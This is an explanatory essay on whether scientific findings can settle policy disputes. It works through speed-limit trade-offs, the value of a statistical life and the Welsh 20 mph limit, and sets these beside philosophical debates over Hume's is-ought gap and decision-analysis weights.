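# Can science settle policy? How facts and values share the work in public disputes

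## What a policy argument is made of

Governments use scientific findings when they set speed limits, license medicines or restrict pollution. Many philosophers and scholars of public policy think that findings can support part of the case for a policy, and that the rest depends on judgements about what matters and how much. People who dislike a policy often complain that somebody got the science wrong, but these scholars think much of the dispute is about those judgements.

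Suppose two people, Ruth and Owen, read the same study of a proposed lower speed limit in their region. The researchers estimate that the limit would prevent 10 deaths a year and add 2 million hours a year to drivers' journeys. Ruth and Owen both understand the study and accept its findings, but Ruth wants the lower limit and Owen wants to keep the old one. A second study with the same results would not change either's mind.

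Ruth and Owen share an *empirical premise*, a step in an argument that says how things are or what would happen, and that observation can test, such as "the lower limit would prevent 10 deaths a year". Each also relies on a *value premise*, a step that says what is good, right, owed or worth more than something else, such as "the state ought to prevent deaths on its roads". Owen may well accept that one too. But the lower limit involves a *trade-off*, a choice in which getting more of one valued thing means accepting less of another. Here, fewer deaths mean more hours spent driving. Ruth and Owen differ over *weight*, how much one valued thing counts against another when they conflict. For example, "preventing one death is worth 200,000 hours of other people's time" states a weight that Owen thinks is too high.

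A person's weights often come from an *ideology*, a linked set of beliefs and values about society that shapes their views on many policies at once. If Owen thinks that adults should run their own risks and that governments should mostly keep out of the way, he will probably oppose other policies besides speed limits. Patrick Fafard, a public policy scholar at the University of Ottawa, gives an example in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. He argues that a small-c conservative government would be unlikely to regulate food companies even if someone could show that this was the best way to cut salt in the national diet, because it objects to that much state influence over people's lives. Such a government could accept the evidence about salt and still refuse.

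### Pricing a speed limit

If an hour of a driver's time is worth $15, the 2 million hours cost $30 million a year, or $3 million for each of the 10 deaths prevented. People should support the limit if they value preventing a death at more than $3 million and oppose it if they value it at less. The researchers can refine the $3 million estimate, but they can't use their data to settle for Ruth and Owen whether preventing a death is worth that much.

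Even the $15 is a weight, since it sets how much an hour of someone's life counts. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for personal travel between cities. Using those values would raise the cost of each death prevented to about $4.4 million or $5.6 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of an hour as a percentage of hourly income, which is sensible but still a convention.

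The price of a death here means what economists call the value of a *statistical life*. A Princeton University account of research by its economist Orley Ashenfelter explained a statistical life as an unspecified life that may be lost. Many people object to the idea of pricing a life, but Ashenfelter remarked that "we do it all the time". A named person's family may well say that no sum is enough. But a speed limit is a choice about people nobody can name yet, and setting any limit above walking pace means accepting some deaths to save travel time.

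American governments have put a value on a life in ways that would help both sides. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. By that weight, Ruth is right by a wide margin. Owen can point to what states did when they raised their rural speed limits in the 1980s. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone looked at the 21 such states with complete data and estimated that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, worth $1.54 million (in 1997 prices) at the average wage.

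Hours make for a cleaner comparison than dollars of different years. A state that accepts a death in return for 125,000 hours would hardly give up 200,000 hours to prevent one, which is what Ruth proposes. The federal figures of $14.2 million a life and $21.80 an hour imply a readiness to give up roughly 650,000. (Reading a weight off a decision does assume that the legislators knew what they were trading, and they may not have.)

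### The argument in steps

With those terms in hand, the argument that science cannot settle policy by itself goes as follows.

1. A policy conclusion says what a government should do.
2. Scientific findings say what is the case, or what would happen if someone did this or that.
3. No "should" follows from findings alone.
4. So the argument needs a value premise as well, and where goals conflict the value premise must include weights.
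5. Science does not supply those weights.
6. So science informs the policy and does not settle it.

Step 2 includes both basic facts and "if-then" claims. The economist Tim Brennan, in The Regulatory Review's *To End Science Denial, Admit That Policymaking Is Not All Science*, distinguishes basic facts, such as the diameter of the Earth, from if-then claims, such as what will happen to a rocket launched at a certain speed. The if-then claims matter more for policy. "If the limit falls, 10 fewer people will die each year" remains an if-then claim however confident the researchers become.

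Step 3 is Hume's law, the thesis that no conclusion about what we ought to do follows from purely factual premises. Some critics reject it, and anyone who agrees with them need not accept the argument's conclusion.

Step 4 requires weights only where goals conflict. If the study had shown that slower traffic flows more smoothly and doesn't lengthen drivers' trips, Ruth and Owen would still need the premise that deaths on the road are bad, but they wouldn't need to weigh those deaths against drivers' time.

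Economists can object to step 5, since some of them measure such weights. Quiggin (2004), in *More research on speeding and road deaths*, mentions asking people what risks they would accept, and looking at the extra pay for dangerous jobs or the cost of medical procedures that people generally think worthwhile. Quiggin noted that most of the resulting estimates are higher than the $1.2 million to $3.2 million per life (in 1997 values) implied by the raised American speed limits. So perhaps science does supply the weights, and it shows that the states with faster roads set too low a value on lives.

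I think this is half right, or at least that is the most one can concede to it.

Such studies do establish what weights people hold. Using those weights to set a speed limit requires a further premise, that a government should trade lives against time at the rate its citizens choose for themselves. Many people accept that premise, but someone could reject it without getting any fact wrong. One reason to reject it is that a roofer who takes extra pay for dangerous work has agreed to the danger, while a child crossing the road hasn't agreed to be put at risk to save a driver a minute.

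Brennan finds the same gap in cost-benefit analysis generally. Its usual defence is that the winners could compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. The winners almost never do this, so somebody still has to judge whether their gains justify the losers' losses. Step 5 therefore still holds, in a narrower form. Researchers can report the weights that people hold, but their findings do not establish which of those weights a government should use.

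### Three readings of the conclusion

"Does not settle" is a slippery phrase, and people take step 6 to mean quite different things.

Science is still relevant to policy, as the speed limit shows. If the researchers had found 100 deaths prevented, the cost would fall to $300,000 per death prevented, and Owen would probably change his mind. If they had found one, it would rise to $30 million, more than twice the federal value, and Ruth might change hers. Their values stay the same, but the policy that best fits those values changes with the evidence. Brennan calls science "necessary but not sufficient" for policy.

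Science can settle a policy dispute when the two sides share the relevant values and disagree only about the facts. Others conclude that it never does, but this is too strong unless they mean only the logical point in step 3. Suppose Ruth and Owen both valued preventing a death at $5 million, and disagreed only because Owen expected the limit to prevent two deaths a year, at a cost of $15 million each. The study would then end their argument.

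The argument supports the more modest claim that findings settle a policy dispute only where the parties already share the relevant values. They can weigh those values very differently and still agree on a policy. Someone who values preventing a death at $5 million and someone who values it at $50 million would both vote for Ruth's limit, because both amounts are more than the limit costs per death prevented.

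In Brennan's view, advocates who tell everyone to "follow the science" towards a policy leave their opponents no way to object except to reject the science.

### Where a dispute lies

Ruth and Owen agree on the facts by stipulation. Real opponents may not, and it can be hard to tell whether they differ over evidence or over values. When the Omicron variant of the coronavirus spread in December 2021, several Western European countries brought back lockdowns of varying strictness and required vaccine passports, while the Biden administration judged such measures unnecessary. The medical ethicist Franklin Miller, in *We can’t just follow the science*, took the contrast as proof that governments with the same evidence can choose differently because they judge values differently. The contrast suggests he is right, but countries also differ in their hospitals and vaccination rates, and those differences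 could explain part of the gap.

*The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis* (Robert and Zeckhauser, 2011) divides policy disagreements into six kinds, three about how the world works and three about values. The right-hand column below applies this scheme to a real dispute like Ruth and Owen's, over the Welsh decision to cut the default speed limit on most street-lit roads from 30 to 20 miles per hour from September 2023.

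| Kind | Domain | Question | In the case of the Welsh limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Facts | What part of the world are we trying to understand? | Deaths on all roads, or only on 20 and 30 mph roads? |
| Model | Facts | What mechanisms explain what happens? | Do lower speeds smooth the flow of traffic? |
| Estimate | Facts | What numbers go into the model? | Will the limit prevent 40 deaths over 30 years, or 440? |
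| Standing | Values | Who counts? | Do drivers passing through count as much as residents? |
| Criteria | Values | What counts? | Does a driver's lost time count at all? |
| Weights | Values | How much does each count? | How many lost hours does one prevented death outweigh? |

Robert and Zeckhauser's examples show that disputes can concern different parts of a policy argument. Economists who argue about the minimum wage may agree on scope and model but disagree about an estimate, such as how strongly the supply of labour responds to pay. The American fight over health insurance in 2009 and 2010 was largely about values: whether immigrants without legal status should have cover (standing), whether the size of the public sector matters in itself (criteria), and how to balance higher premiums for the young and healthy against cover for the uninsured (weights). Senate Republicans and Democrats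 split completely, and Robert and Zeckhauser infer that ideology and values, with help from party loyalty, must have driven the split. The inference is plausible, but the effect of party loyalty is hard to separate from that of values. They concede that loyalty probably led many legislators to vote differently than they otherwise would have on the 2010 financial regulation bill.

The Welsh case is clearer because one team of officials reached two verdicts from a single set of estimates. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) gives central estimates, over 30 years, of £1.4 billion for the safety benefit and £6.4 billion for the cost of longer journeys. Once the gains from more walking and cycling and the cost of new signs are included, the policy comes out about £4.5 billion worse than doing nothing, but it comes out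 £1.9 billion better if journey times are left out. The officials printed both totals and wrote that ministers would wish to "take a view as to the weight" of the lost time. Julie James, the minister responsible, said she was "satisfied that the benefits justify the likely costs".

A critic could fairly say that the officials set aside the one large cost that counted decisively against the policy. The officials openly explained that they worried the standard way of valuing travel time could undermine the government's aims on health and climate. There is also a serious question about whether tiny delays add up. The average trip would take less than a minute longer, and trips delayed by under two minutes account for 74% of the total cost. Whether a million people losing a minute each is as bad as adding up the minutes would imply depends partly on how people experience small delays and partly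 on what should count.

Better evidence could in principle have settled the matter even for someone who counts every lost minute, but only if nearly all the uncertainties had been resolved in the policy's favour. The officials estimated the journey-time cost at £2.7 billion to £8.9 billion. With the lowest of those figures and the highest figures for safety and for walking and cycling, the policy's benefits exceed its costs by roughly £0.7 billion, with drivers' time included.

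By autumn 2026 the argument had moved to results. Groves (2026), in *Senedd rejects Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*, reports that the Welsh parliament voted 51 to 37 against a Reform motion to end the default limit. Reform's Jason O'Connell cited the 91 people who died on Welsh roads in 2025. Labour's Vikki Howells objected that this total covers roads of every speed, and pointed out that collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads had fallen by 300 between 2022 and 2025. Both figures can be true. The disagreement is about which roads to count, and Howells's choice is better for judging an urban speed limit.

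Later figures look good for the limit, but should be read with some caution. *Casualties on Wales’ 20mph and 30mph roads fall by 35%* (Mansfield, 2026) gives provisional police counts of 378 casualties on those roads between April and June 2026, against 584 in the same months of 2023. But the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* records a 20% fall on the same roads from 2025 to 2026, when the default limit was 20mph throughout. So something besides the change of limit affects these numbers, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two.

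Scope is the hardest of the six to treat as a factual question because, as Robert and Zeckhauser acknowledge, a choice about what to include often follows from a view about who or what counts. They also expect some of the confusion to be deliberate, since persuading people to change their values is hard and advocates will often present a difference in values as a difference over data. Telling the two apart is useful because people who disagree about an estimate can agree to investigate further, while people who disagree about weights have to bargain. The Welsh order left some room for bargaining by letting councils keep a 30 mph limit on main routes where pedestrians and cyclists do not need to mix with traffic.

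## Whether an "ought" can be drawn from findings

Hume's law, step 3 of the argument, takes its name from one paragraph in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume noticed that writers on morality begin by proving the existence of God or describing human affairs, using statements joined by "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to statements that all contain "ought". He asked them to explain how this new relation could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

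Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought" is more cautious than the law named after him. He asked for a reason for the step and wrote that it "seems altogether inconceivable", but he did not say that nobody could ever justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took Hume to forbid the step, while others think he meant only that people need feelings of approval and disapproval to discover virtue and vice in the first place.

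The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1959 that Hume himself draws an "ought" from facts. Hume concluded that the "monkish virtues", such as fasting and celibacy, are really vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, answers that Hume was relying on a further premise, that any such trait is a vice, which he had nearly stated a few lines earlier. Hume was therefore drawing a value from a fact and another value, which his law allows. "The lower limit would save lives, so we should adopt it" also leaves out a value premise, which is easy to miss because nearly everyone would supply the same one.

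### Moore and the meaning of "good"

People often confuse Hume's law with the "naturalistic fallacy", a phrase coined by the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Hume's law concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, whereas Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, asked what goodness is. He argued that a writer can define a horse by listing its parts and properties, but that "good", like "yellow", stands for something simple and can't be defined this way. Physicists can describe the light vibrations that go with yellow, but those vibrations aren't what anyone means by the word. Similarly, all good things might also be pleasant, but philosophers who conclude from this that goodness and pleasantness are the same thing commit the naturalistic fallacy.

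Under Hume's law, the argument "the new limit makes people happier, so it is good" lacks a premise, that whatever makes people happier is good. Anyone may add that premise, and Moore would object only if they defended it by saying that "good" means "makes people happier". If that definition were correct, it would offer a way round Hume's law, because a survey of happiness could then establish what is good.

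Moore's main reason for thinking that no such definition works is the open question argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* sets out. Someone who knows that a man is a bachelor can't sensibly wonder whether he is unmarried, but someone who knows that a thing is pleasant can still wonder whether it is good. So "good" doesn't seem to mean "pleasant". However, before modern chemistry, a person could know that a glass held water and still wonder whether it held H2O, even though water is H2O. So Moore's argument may show that nobody can define goodness as a natural property without showing that nobody could discover that it is one.

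### Prior's "or"

The logician Arthur Prior attacked Hume's law in 1960 using only the rules of logic. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, gives one of Prior's examples. A true statement stays true when "or" and any other statement are added to it. So from the fact that the English commonly drink tea, it follows that either they commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

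If this either-or statement counts as moral, a moral conclusion follows from a fact about tea. If it doesn't, then it and the false but factual claim that tea-drinking is *not* common in England are two non-moral premises, and together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Hume's law, which says that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises alone, seems to fail either way.

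Nobody will defend a policy with an argument like this, but anyone who calls step 3 a point of logic still needs to answer Prior. Pigden argued in 1989 that the validity of the first inference doesn't depend on its moral words. The inference remains valid if "are hedgehogs" replaces "ought to be shot".

Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives a more general answer. It treats "people ought to keep their promises" as true when people keep their promises in every possible world that counts as ideal. If the facts stay fixed but different worlds count as ideal, purely factual truths stay true, while the "ought" statement can become false. A valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion, so the facts don't entail the "ought".

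Her theorem makes an exception for conclusions that the premises guarantee whichever worlds count as ideal. Prior's first inference falls under this exception. If tea-drinking is common, the "either-or" statement is true under any ideals, so it offers no guidance about New Zealanders. His second inference fails because its premises, taken together, are not purely factual. If tea-drinking is uncommon, the truth of the "either-or" premise depends entirely on the ideals.

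The same exception covers a case that does matter for policy. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that if "ought" implies "can", then the fact that someone cannot do a thing entails that it is false that they ought to do it. Engineers who show that no brake could stop a loaded lorry within five metres at 60 miles per hour have refuted any claim that manufacturers ought to fit one. Findings can therefore rule out a policy by showing that it is impossible, though showing that a policy ought to be adopted still requires a value premise.

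Russell defends Hume's law, that an "ought" does not follow logically from an "is", partly by comparing it with similar principles. Statements about the future do not follow logically from statements about the past, and statements about all cases do not follow from statements about some. Few people dispute either principle, and she proves Hume's law in the same way as these two.

A critic can use the same comparison to argue that findings may support an "ought" without logically proving it, just as evidence supports the forecast of 10 fewer deaths a year. Qu reads Hume as ruling out this looser support too, but Hume was just as strict about reasoning from past to future, and hardly anyone has stopped making forecasts because of this. A better reply is that people can check forecasts. If the region lowers its limit, Ruth and Owen can count the deaths and see whether the researchers were right.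 It is hard to think of anything they could count that would show whether preventing one death is worth 200,000 hours of driving.

### Searle's promise

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive a man's duty from an everyday fact, the words the man had spoken. The argument has five steps, roughly as follows.

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
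2. Jones has promised to pay Smith.
3. Jones has taken on an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under that obligation.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle got from 1 to 2 by adding only facts about the situation, namely that the men speak English and that Jones is sober, serious and not acting in a play. He thought the move from 2 to 3 followed from the meaning of "promise", since a promise, unlike a statement of intention, commits the speaker. The later moves hold "other things being equal". The final "ought" applies to Jones whether or not he wants to pay.

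The obvious objection is that Searle relied on an unstated value premise, "people ought to keep their promises". He replied that this principle is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides", because recognising something as a promise already means granting that its maker ought, other things being equal, to keep it. He treated whether a society should have the practice of promising as a separate question.

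Other critics doubted that step 2 is a plain fact. Sikora (1975) agreed that a promise entails an obligation but denied that facts alone can establish that a promise took place. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, drew on Searle's later work to object to the derivation. By 1995 Searle held that promises, like other institutional facts, exist only because people collectively accept rules that assign rights and duties. If that is so, "Jones promised" already reports a duty, and the derivation contained a value from the start.

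This criticism looks right. An anthropologist can report that under a duelling code an insulted officer is obliged to fight, and nobody who rejects duelling will conclude that the officer ought to fight. Searle considered an objection of this kind and answered that a parallel argument about what "they" call promising does not undermine the original one. But the original argument works only for people who take part in promising and accept its rules, and accepting those rules commits them to a value.

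Even if Searle is right, his derivation helps little with policy. Suppose a minister promised voters that she would never change the old speed limit. By Searle's reasoning she ought to keep her word, other things being equal. Campaigners then point to the 10 deaths a year, and other things are no longer equal. Such reasons are common in policy disputes, and Searle accepted that once someone gives a reason against keeping a promise, the case typically calls for evaluation.

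### Putnam on "cruel"

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, doubted that people can sort statements into facts and values to begin with. His best-known example, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), is the word "cruel". A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion is describing the king and explaining the rebellion, but also criticising the king.

Defenders of the fact/value distinction usually try to split a word like "cruel" into a description ("causes great suffering") and an expression of disapproval. Putnam thought the split fails. Surgeons who operated before anaesthetics caused terrible pain but weren't usually cruel, and a person can be cruel to someone without causing any obvious pain. So people need to share some of the outlook that makes cruelty seem wrong in order to pick out the cruel acts.

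Putnam was probably right that "cruel" has an evaluation built into it, but this doesn't refute Hume's law. If he was right, "the king was cruel" isn't a purely factual premise, so the law doesn't apply to inferences from it. His point makes the law less useful, though, because it covers fewer statements than people assume. How many scientific findings it covers depends on what those findings are.

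In policy disputes, words like "cruel" tend to shift the disagreement rather than end it. Two prison inspectors may agree that inmates spend 23 hours a day alone in their cells but disagree about whether that is cruel. Even if they agree that it is, they may differ over how to weigh the cruelty against the safety of guards.

### Harris's science of values

Sam Harris, an American writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, made the boldest popular case against step 3 in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). In outline it runs:

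1. Values concern the well-being of conscious creatures.
2. Well-being depends on facts about the world and about brains.
3. So science can determine values.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Some people have better lives than others, and the differences surely have something to do with the state of their brains and surroundings. Harris's "landscape" is a map of possible lives and societies, with flourishing at the peaks and misery in the valleys. He allows that there may be several peaks.

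Premise 1 is a value premise, and Harris defends it by imagining a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. He argues that if "bad" applies to anything, it applies to that universe, and that any change that relieves the misery is an improvement. Most people will agree, but they have agreed only that well-being matters. They may also think that honesty matters for its own sake, or that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Harris rejects the last view, asking whether it would make any sense to withhold a cure for psychopathy from a murderer as part of the punishment. Someone who believes in desert may still think the murderer should serve a sentence first, and it is hard to see how a brain scan could contribute to that argument.

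"Well-being" is also disputed. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that a person enjoying constant pleasure and a person living the active life Aristotle admired would no doubt be in different brain states. In his view, deciding which state is better is a moral problem, not an empirical one.

Harris concedes that his position is partly philosophical but replies that the same is true of all science. Physicists can't prove by experiment that people ought to respect evidence, and they don't abandon physics because somebody refuses to. He argues that a science of morality may likewise start from an assumption, such as that universal misery is bad. He dismisses Moore's open question as a word game.

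The comparison with physics is his best reply, but it is inconsistent with the claim that findings alone can establish an "ought". If a science of morality has to begin by assuming a value, its conclusions follow from findings together with that value, as Hume's law requires. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the assumed value settles less than the assumption physicists share. Physicists who disagree about a particle both accept that evidence counts, which is enough for an experiment to decide between them. Ruth and Owen both accept that universal misery would be bad, but this gets them no closer to agreeing on a speed limit. Many thoughtful people reject any assumption strong enough to decide between them, such as "maximise total well-being".

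Harris also compares morality with health. Nobody can define "healthy" precisely, yet nobody says that medicine has no answers to questions about health. *Morality and relativistic vertigo*, a post by Academian on the forum LessWrong, praised the comparison, but a commenter replied that it undermines Harris's case. Everyone agrees that a person who starts coughing blood has become less healthy, the commenter argued, but where the idea of health is in dispute, as it often is in psychiatry, sensible people do question the authority of medicine. Another commenter asked whether good stamina is healthier than greater alertness, and a third recalled a dispute over whether deaf people are ill or a linguistic minority.

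The comparison works well for coughing blood, but most policies are more like the choice facing a cancer patient whose doctor says that a drug will probably add three months of life and cause severe nausea. Even if the doctor knows everything about the drug, the patient still has to decide whether the extra months are worth the nausea.

A patient weighs gains and losses within one life, whereas policies divide them between people. Suppose researchers could measure well-being perfectly, and a health service could afford only one of two programmes. The first would raise the well-being of 100 very badly off people by 10 points each, and the second would raise that of 1,000 comfortable people by 2 points each. The first adds 1,000 points in total and the second adds 2,000. Even if they agree on every measurement, someone who wants the largest total will choose the second, and someone who gives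 priority to the worst off will choose the first.

Harris could say that unfairness makes people miserable and so counts as a loss of well-being. It often does make them miserable, and the researchers should include that misery in their figures, but they would still need a rule for combining the figures. Harris also suggests that moral reasoning could include exchanging perspectives, so that people judge an arrangement as if they might occupy any place in it. Thinkers who have tried this test have reached different rules. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who didn't know which place they would occupy would choose the highest average well-being. John Rawls thought they would give priority to the position of the worst off.

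Harris distinguishes questions that have no answer in practice from questions that have no answer in principle, and he is right that many moral questions are only hard to investigate. The choice between the two programmes is not one of these, because the example already includes all the data.

### Means and ends

Harris's argument is much stronger where people already share a goal. Suppose a region is determined to halve the deaths on one road within two years, and researchers find that only a lower speed limit would achieve this. Then, given the goal, the region ought to lower the limit. The findings do produce an "ought" here, but it is only about the means to the goal and does not justify the goal itself. In the same sense, a poisoner whose victim survives can say he ought to have used more poison, but that does not justify the poisoning.

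Even this modest "ought" is open to dispute. Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought reason requires people to take the known means to their ends. Most people would accept the requirement, but they can meet it either by taking the means or by giving up the end. If the only way to end all road deaths is to take every vehicle off the road, most people will settle for fewer deaths rather than conclude that governments ought to do so. Researchers can show what people would have to give up to reach a goal, and people then decide whether to pursue it.

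A region usually also has more than one way to reach its goal. Speed cameras and safer crossings might halve the deaths too, but they would burden different people in different ways, so the region has to weigh trade-offs again when it chooses a method.

Findings can still push people to change their values. Academian imagines someone who believes that teachers should be allowed to hit their pupils and that children should grow up not to be violent. If a careful study showed that hitting children makes them more likely to commit violent crimes as adults, that person would have to decide which belief matters more. This probably happens often in real arguments. But the study would not show which belief matters more, and as a commenter noted, some people will not see a conflict at all. Someone who believes in strict duties can hold that masturbation and adultery are both wrong, even if a study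 finds that the first makes the second less likely.

### Moral truth without moral science

Hume's law doesn't imply that morality is only a matter of opinion, though people sometimes suspect that anyone who defends it must think so. Pigden makes the point with a comparison from Russell. Nobody can deduce the future from the past, but people don't conclude from this that statements about the future are neither true nor false. Similarly, "the state ought to lower the limit" may be true regardless of what anyone thinks, even though no set of findings entails it.

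Moore himself believed in moral truths. The view that he made famous, moral non-naturalism, holds that moral properties exist and are not identical with any natural property. A non-naturalist could say that there is a correct weight for a life against drivers' time, and that Owen has got it wrong. But she wouldn't expect an experiment to reveal it, any more than mathematicians expect to prove a theorem by measuring triangles. She would argue with Owen about principles and cases, perhaps asking whether he would still hold his view if he lived beside the road. (Whether some people are better at such arguments than others bears on how much authority experts should have.)

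A harder challenge to the argument comes from moral realists who think that goodness is a natural property. Philosophers such as Richard Boyd have developed this view by analogy with water and H2O. If they are right, research might one day discover what goodness consists in, much as chemists discovered what water consists of. Hume's law would still hold, because that discovery, like "water is H2O", would not be a truth of logic. But it would threaten step 5, the claim that science does not supply the weights.

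This possibility can't be ruled out, but the analogy breaks down because there is no agreed sample to test for a disputed weight. Chemists could investigate water because people already largely agreed on which stuff in the lakes and wells to test. A researcher who wants to know what good speed limits have in common must first decide which limits are good, and Ruth and Owen would choose different ones.

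## When shared values let the facts decide

Ruth and Owen still disagree because the price of preventing a death under the lower limit falls between the values they each place on preventing one. In other decisions, everyone wants the same thing, and good information can end the argument. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, built a thought experiment around this difference in *Values*, a chapter of his book *The Honest Broker* (2007).

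Pielke imagines about fifty people in an auditorium who must decide whether to take refuge in the basement after somebody shouts that a tornado is coming. They all want to survive, so they need to know where the tornado is, how fast it is moving and how strong it is. He then has the same people decide whether to permit abortion in their community. They have no common goal on this question, and Pielke argues that no amount of new knowledge would bring the two sides to agree.

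David Pannell of the University of Western Australia describes the contrast further in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, on the site Pannell Discussions. In "tornado politics" people use information to compare their options, while in "abortion politics" they use it to justify a position they already hold. If a scientist offers a relevant fact in abortion politics, one side will probably seize on it. Pielke doesn't think either kind is better, but his list of contrasts also pairs "rational" with "emotional", which is unhelpful. People running from a tornado aren't calm, and Ruth and Owen could calmly disagree about a speed limit for years.

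### Pielke's two conditions

For science to be decisive, Pielke writes, people must agree on values and uncertainty must be low. A 2002 mid-air collision shows that agreement on values is not enough by itself. Late on 1 July, a cargo jet and a Russian charter plane were on a collision course over southern Germany. *The Honest Broker* recounts that the charter's collision-avoidance system signalled the pilot to climb at almost the same instant as a ground controller told him to dive. Everyone wanted the planes to miss each other. The crew followed the controller, the planes collided, and all 71 people on board died.

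The argument doesn't require low uncertainty, however. In Pannell's version of the story, people can stay in the basement, which is fairly safe, or travel to a proper tornado shelter, which is completely safe if they get there. Suppose that 5% of those who stay will die, and that anyone the tornado catches on the road will die too. Then people who only want to survive should travel if the chance of being caught is below 5%. If a forecaster puts that chance at 30%, it is very uncertain whether the tornado would catch them, but they should still stay. Uncertainty leaves the choice open only when the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the point where the best option changes, as they would if one forecaster said 2% and another said 20%.

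### Where the line falls

We can also make the condition about values exact. Suppose a government wants to reduce head injuries among cyclists. Policy A makes helmets compulsory by law, and policy B is an advertising campaign. On invented scales of 0 to 10, A scores 8 on health and 5 on liberty, and B scores 3 on health and 7 on liberty. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a person gives to health, and 1 − *w* the weight they give to liberty.

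- A's total: 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w*
- B's total: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

A scores higher when 5 + 3*w* is greater than 7 − 4*w*, or when *w* is above 2/7 (about 0.29). The law scores five points higher than the campaign on health and two points lower on liberty, so it suits anyone who thinks a point of health is worth more than two-fifths of a point of liberty.

The evidence settles the choice if everyone's weight is above 0.29, but not if some people's weights are above it and others' are below. Specialists call the range of weights over which a ranking holds a "weight stability interval", the subject of *Weight stability intervals for multi criteria decision analysis*. For the law, it runs from 2/7 (about 0.29) to 1.

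Now suppose a new study finds that the law discourages many people from cycling, so they lose the exercise and A's health score falls to 4. A's total becomes 5 − *w*, which beats B's only when *w* is above 2/3, because the law is now one point ahead on health and still two points behind on liberty.

| Weight on health | Before the study (A, B) | After the study (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.6, 6.2: campaign | 4.8, 6.2: campaign |
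| 0.5 | 6.5, 5.0: law | 4.5, 5.0: campaign |
| 0.8 | 7.4, 3.8: law | 4.2, 3.8: law |

The study moved the line, and the person in the middle row changed sides. A study like this can also start a dispute. If everyone's weight lay between 0.4 and 0.9, they would all have chosen the law before the study and been split after it.

If A's health score fell to 2, the campaign would be ahead on both health and liberty, and everyone would choose it whatever weight they gave each. Findings can therefore settle a choice for people with very different values if they show that one option is worse in every respect. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) calls this principle dominance and allows officials to drop an option that comes last on every criterion.

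### Where the scores come from

The 5 for liberty was a judgement, not a measurement. The method in the UK government's guide also relies on judgement to score options. Experts and other interested parties, usually in a workshop, give the best option on each criterion 100 and the worst 0, then place the rest in between. For measurable criteria such as fuel consumption, the simple version of the method assumes that each extra unit is worth as much as the last.

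A weight also has meaning only in relation to the scales it applies to. If officials scored health out of 100 and left liberty out of 10, the original helmet law would win at any weight above about 0.04. The guide therefore tells people to weight the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion, rather than the criterion's general importance. A family may care more about safety than anything else in a car, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should hardly affect which one they buy.

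The use of judgement in scoring doesn't make the result arbitrary, as a British ranking of drugs shows. At a one-day workshop, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, nine to the user and seven to other people, and weighted each kind. The resulting paper, *Drug harms in the UK*, ranked alcohol as the most harmful, with 72 points against 55 for heroin and 54 for crack cocaine. Harm to others accounted for 46 of alcohol's points but only 17 of crack's. Someone who thought the panel had overweighted harm to others would have to cut its weight to less than two-fifths of the panel's figure before crack overtook alcohol. Someone who considered harm to users to be the users' own business would put alcohol even further ahead.

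A critic could still dispute the scores themselves. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) considered the same method for the British government and called it subjective, because users may reach "different outcomes on the same evidence dependent on their preferences".

### Disputes that evidence closed

Medicine has some of the clearest cases. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial early, in 1989, and prescriptions fell sharply. Doctors shared the goal of keeping patients alive, so once they accepted the results, they no longer disagreed about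 whether to give these patients the drugs.

Pielke's example, in a University of Colorado (2023) podcast, is vaccine approval, which he thinks expert committees generally handle well. In December 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits of the Pfizer-BioNTech coronavirus vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. In the main trial, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had fallen ill with Covid-19. Agreement was easier because the benefits and risks both concerned health and fell largely on the same people. The same data did not settle who should get the first doses or whether employers could require vaccination.

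Jonathan Adler, an American law professor, thinks such cases are rare. In *Devaluing Science* (The New Atlantis, 2007), he limits them to choices with few options and a general consensus on values. They may be rare among disputes that reach the news, but engineers and doctors settle questions about bridge loads and drug doses every day, and hardly anyone hears about it because nobody objects.

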